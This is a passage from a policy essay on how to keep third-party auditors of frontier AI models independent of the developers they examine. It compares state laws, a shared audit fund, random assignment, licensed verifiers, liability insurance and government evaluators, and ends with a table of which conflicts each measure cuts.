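The law has other gaps. It covers audits of "internal controls, processes, or systems", so a test of whether a model can break into a computer network may fall outside it. The auditor must give its report to the developer, but nobody has to publish it. Licensed accountants satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's standards, and the state accountancy board handles complaints against them. Those standards are detailed, but accounting firms are among the auditors most likely to have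 a consulting business to protect.

The second law, SB 813, creates a voluntary scheme in which California can approve "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. A state agency must set the rules for qualifying and suspending these verifiers by 2028, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Verifiers must be free of the developer's control and report each year on any change in their funding that is relevant to their independence.

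An earlier version of the bill would have protected developers from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Under the final law, a court can consider an audit but doesn't have to accept its conclusion. Developers therefore gain less from a lenient certificate, but they also have less reason to seek any certificate.

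The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, called it the first such AI safety law in the nation, though Connecticut had approved a pilot program for similar verifiers that spring. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know things that officials don't, but consulting them also gives the industry a say in who is fit to audit it, the kind of influence Stigler warned about.

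### Promises that bind and promises that don't

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and California's existing frontier AI law both require developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate". New York will begin enforcing its law in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

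New York can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. A company that promised to use only evaluators with no other business ties to it could be fined for breaking that promise. But a company that promised only to "consult external experts where appropriate" would face little risk of a fine, so the law gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague.

New York and Illinois also require a privately held developer to give the state a list of everyone who owns at least 5% of it. Once the developer's shares trade publicly, the threshold rises to 50%, so it may have nobody left to list. Neither state requires a similar list from auditors. In the earlier example of a shared owner, the auditor's parent company owned only 1% of the developer, which gave it enough at stake to keep the auditor quiet but would put it below both thresholds.

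Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes a developer's board or an equivalent body responsible for ensuring that the developer's risk management works. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that this commitment lets developers decide who does the checking and places no direct duties on an outside auditor. Koivula and Tlaie note that the code does require independent assessments in certain circumstances.

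The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it describes four layers of control: the developer's own safeguards, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the auditors' reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method.

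If the board committee hired the auditor, managers would find it harder to replace one who criticised them. Press accounts mention no rule requiring this. The committee would still answer to the company's shareholders, who may also not want bad news published. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

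Evaluators and researchers have written their own rules too. AEF-1, the evaluators' standard on testing conditions and conflicts of interest, is voluntary, so it mainly gives readers something to compare a report with. Evaluators had already said how long such tests often need, so readers could tell that SecureBio had little time with OpenAI's Astra, but OpenAI didn't have to allow more time.

The September 2026 public letter on embedded evaluation is stricter than the Illinois law on one point, because it rules out evaluators that do other significant business with frontier developers. But none of the three minimum conditions that The Straits Times reported covers who chooses the evaluator.

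### A shared fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into one fund, which would then choose and pay the evaluators. It would work in five steps:

1. Each developer contributes a fixed share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, for example 0.05%.
2. An independent nonprofit runs the fund, with advice from the industry and civil society.
3. The fund sets minimum standards for evaluators and approves methods of testing.
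4. It assigns evaluators to developers and pays them.
5. It replaces each developer's evaluator after a set period.

They also want a protected channel through which evaluators can report interference, and sanctions for developers that retaliate.

Koivula and Tlaie estimated in 2025 that paying 0.05% of its capital spending would cost a leading company between $10m and $50m a year. Six companies paying that much would raise $60m to $300m a year, at least four times what METR received in 2024. The industry can afford it, since Anthropic alone expects to invest far more in its partnership with Accenture than it would pay under this formula. The formula may need changing, though, because a developer that rents its computers has little capital spending.

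The harder problem is keeping the fund independent of its contributors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could start it. Suppose six developers contribute equally and the fund pays an evaluator $12m a year. If one developer leaves and the fund cuts every payment by a sixth, the evaluator loses $2m a year, the same amount the client was worth in the earlier reporting example. With that example's other numbers unchanged, a self-interested evaluator would stay quiet if it thought a harsh report had more than a 28% chance of driving the developer away.

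A developer may be less willing to leave a well-known fund than to drop one evaluator, but it could not threaten to leave if contributions were compulsory. New York and Illinois already charge each large developer a share of the cost of administering their AI laws. A legislature could use the same kind of levy to pay auditors.

A levy would still leave the developer in control of access.

### Random assignment

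Random assignment stops developers from choosing their own auditors, and it can work even if developers still pay for the audits. A regulator or fund would keep a list of qualified evaluators, randomly pick one with the right expertise for each developer, and appoint it for several years at a fixed price. The developer could not reject or dismiss the evaluator. Gujarat's permanent scheme for pollution audits already works much like this, but with yearly assignments.

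The United States considered something similar for credit ratings after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2010 the Senate approved a plan for a board, made up mostly of investors, that would choose which agency gave the first rating to each structured-finance product (a bond built from many loans, such as mortgages). The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required the SEC to study the idea before deciding whether to adopt it. SEC staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion, which the SEC held the next May. The SEC never set up the system, and issuers still choose their rating agencies.

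The plan therefore stalled before it could be tested, but its history shows that a study can be a quiet way to shelve a reform, even soon after a crisis that the old system helped cause.

A better objection is that evaluators have less reason to compete by improving their methods if a draw decides who gets the work. Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, makes this point in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* against a rival proposal that relies on competition, but the objection applies to any random draw.

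One answer is to give more accurate evaluators a better chance in the draw. If the most accurate of three evaluators had three tickets, the next had two and the least accurate had one, the most accurate would win half the work on average. A similar rule improved audits in Mayhew, Obermire and Hurley's laboratory markets. The regulator would still need a reliable way to measure accuracy, which is difficult because many findings in AI are matters of judgement.

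### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a different approach in 2023. The government would decide how safe AI must be but let private organisations work out how to check it. Fathom, a nonprofit, has turned a similar idea into model legislation. Fathom's version has four steps:

1. The government sets standards for outcomes, such as how much harm is acceptable.
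2. It licenses several private verifiers.
3. A developer that wants some protection from lawsuits chooses a verifier and pays for certification.
4. The government withdraws the licence of a verifier that fails to make its clients meet the standards.

Supporters argue that private verifiers know the technology better than officials do and that competition will push them to improve. In Hadfield and Clark's version, a verifier could also penalize the developer. Scholl points out that verifiers lack this power in Fathom's version, so they could punish a client only by dropping it and losing the income. Clark works for one of the companies these verifiers would oversee.

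Scholl thinks that developers will pick whichever verifier is fastest and cheapest, and that verifiers will do the minimum the government requires. He compares the verifiers with credit-rating agencies before 2008, which also had official recognition. If one agency refused to give a package of loans the top rating, the bank could go to another.

Chile's vehicle inspection stations are probably better evidence for his case. They became much more lenient once drivers could go elsewhere, even though the government licensed them and visited every week.

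The defence is that a verifier would fear losing its licence, and with it all its clients. But the government would first have to notice that the verifier was lax, and disasters are too rare to show this reliably. Suppose a careful verifier certifies ten models that each have a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster, while a lax one certifies ten with a 3% chance. After five years, there is a 40% chance that the careful verifier has had a disaster and a 22% chance that the lax one has had none. A regulator that judged verifiers only by outcomes would often punish careful ones or miss lax ones. It would do better to repeat some of the verifiers' tests.

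The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. These developers could no longer avoid scrutiny by declining to take part, but they could still choose the verifier they liked best.

### Insurers that lose money on bad audits

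The Institute for Law & AI proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer pays when something goes wrong, so it has its own reason to look for flaws, even if the developer chose it and pays the premium.

Suppose an insurance policy pays up to $1bn. Each year, a sound model has a 0.1% chance of causing a claim for the full amount, and a flawed one has a 1% chance. The expected claims are therefore $1m a year for the sound model and $10m for the flawed one. An insurer that misses the flaw and charges the price for a sound model loses $9m a year on average, while a certifier that misses it keeps its fee and may never learn of the mistake.

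Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners formed an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, and that this association grew into the first TÜV. TÜV Rheinland belongs to the same tradition, but it certified PIP's breast implants for a fee without insuring them.

An insurer has a financial reason to prevent only the losses it has to cover. If a disaster caused $50bn of damage, the insurer in the example would still pay no more than $1bn, or 2% of the harm. It would pay nothing for harm for which the developer wasn't legally liable. Koivula and Tlaie also see insurance as useful but warn that the risks from AI may be global and systemic. An insurer can cover thousands of car accidents because they rarely happen at once, whereas one flaw in a popular model could lead to claims worldwide on the same day.

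An insurer also has no need to tell the public what it finds. It could charge $9m more to cover the flawed model, and the developer could pay and release it anyway. Insurers would therefore need to be required to publish serious findings or report them to a regulator.

Brundage and colleagues report that insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude AI from their policies, and want governments to decide quickly. Two of the paper's authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which may gain if the market for AI insurance grows.

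### Government evaluators

A government could also test the models itself. Public evaluators don't need fees from developers, and a law could give them the right to enter a developer's offices and see its records. In the breast-implant case, a government inspection uncovered the fraud that TÜV Rheinland had missed, though reports of ruptures had already alerted the regulator.

Companies can still capture public evaluators. At the FAA, for example, managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts. According to Infosecurity Magazine, President Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, so an evaluator inside his administration would have little reason to expect support if it tried to hold up a release.

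Testing by several governments could make capture less damaging. The British and American governments have different interests in an American developer, so if both countries' institutes tested the same model, each would be a check on the other. But both institutes could miss the same problems.

Governments can also pay private auditors to test AI systems instead of doing the work themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, already gives money to METR. Officials would then choose the evaluator and check its work, but an evaluator that criticised government policy might worry about its next grant.

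### Smaller safeguards

Several proposals let the developer keep hiring the auditor but limit the harm to the auditor's independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and for standard contract terms, so that developers can't shop around for an auditor that will accept easier ones. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards.

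This would fill the biggest gap in the Illinois law. But Brundage and colleagues also want AI companies, alongside donors, investors and insurers, to fund studies of how good the auditors are. A company would then help pay both its auditor and the people who grade that auditor, so the money should probably pass through a fund that the company doesn't control.

Limiting the share of income an auditor can take from one client reduces what it loses if that client leaves. FAR.AI's 10% limit applies to income from all AI developers combined. If the limit were 10% per client, an evaluator with six developers as clients could earn up to 60% of its income from them. But Enron's fees were a small enough share of Andersen's total income to meet either limit, so the limit would have to apply to the income of the office or team that does the audit.

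Cooling-off periods reduce the value of a future job but don't eliminate it. Suppose an evaluator's employee hopes to earn $300,000 a year more at a developer for the next five years. Making them wait a year cuts the gain from $1.5m to $1.2m. The delay may do more to prevent an explicit deal, because the employee would have to trust the developer to keep its promise a year after the report came out. But a long ban could deter good people who don't want to be barred from most jobs in their field.

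A public register of interests would show who owns shares in what, who used to work where and which donors have stakes in developers. But the laboratory experiments on disclosure suggest that readers wouldn't discount a conflicted report enough. A register would be more useful to regulators, who could check it before approving an evaluator, and to researchers looking for the kind of pattern that exposed Moody's.

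A ban on side services would stop an evaluator from selling consulting to a developer or earning money from the developer's products. It would rule out Accenture's current arrangement with Anthropic. The research on accounting firms' consulting fees was inconclusive, so the case for a ban rests largely on the appearance of a conflict of interest and on scandals such as Andersen's.

### Which ties each measure cuts

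The table covers five ties: the fee, the hope of repeat business, access to models and staff, ownership, and careers.

| Measure | Ties it cuts or weakens | Ties it leaves | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on pay that depends on results | Part of the fee | The rest of the fee and all the others | Weak: agents on a flat fee still favoured their clients in the laboratory |
| Shared fund that chooses and pays | Fee, repeat business | Access, ownership, careers | Good but indirect: Gujarat tested it together with other changes |
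| Random assignment for a fixed term | Repeat business | Fee if the developer pays, access, ownership, careers | Good: Gujarat, Italian towns and laboratory markets, but none in AI |
| Licensed verifiers chosen by developers | None by itself | All five | Mostly unfavourable: Chilean garages, disputed for credit ratings |
| Compulsory insurance | None, but the insurer pays for its mistakes | All five | No direct test in AI |
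| Government evaluators | Fee, repeat business, most ownership | Careers, and access unless the law compels it | Mixed: French regulator and FAA |
| Ban on shared owners | Ownership | Fee, repeat business, access, careers | Moderate: two rating agencies, one research team |
| Limit on income from one client | Fee and repeat business, partly | Access, ownership, careers | Indirect: it would have missed Andersen |
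| Ban on side services | Other business with the developer | All five | Disputed: studies of accounting fees |
| Cooling-off periods | Careers, partly | Fee, repeat business, access, ownership | No direct test |
| Register of interests | None, but it exposes ownership and careers | All five | Mixed: disclosure can make advice worse |
| Backchecks by an "auditor of auditors" | None, but lies become riskier | All five | Good for measurements, weaker for judgements |

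No measure in the table ends auditors' dependence on developers for access unless a law requires developers to grant it. The Illinois law comes closest, since it entitles the auditor to everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit. But the developer picks the auditor, and a cautious auditor may not ask for much.

Rules that disqualify evaluators can also make random selection less effective by shrinking the pool. Suppose ten evaluators are competent to test a particular developer. Two share an owner with it, another two sell it other services, and three more have already served the maximum term. A regulator that excluded all seven would have only three to choose from, and the developer could guess fairly well which one it would get. Strict independence rules therefore require more evaluators, but a new evaluator's first experts will often come from the developers it is meant to examine.
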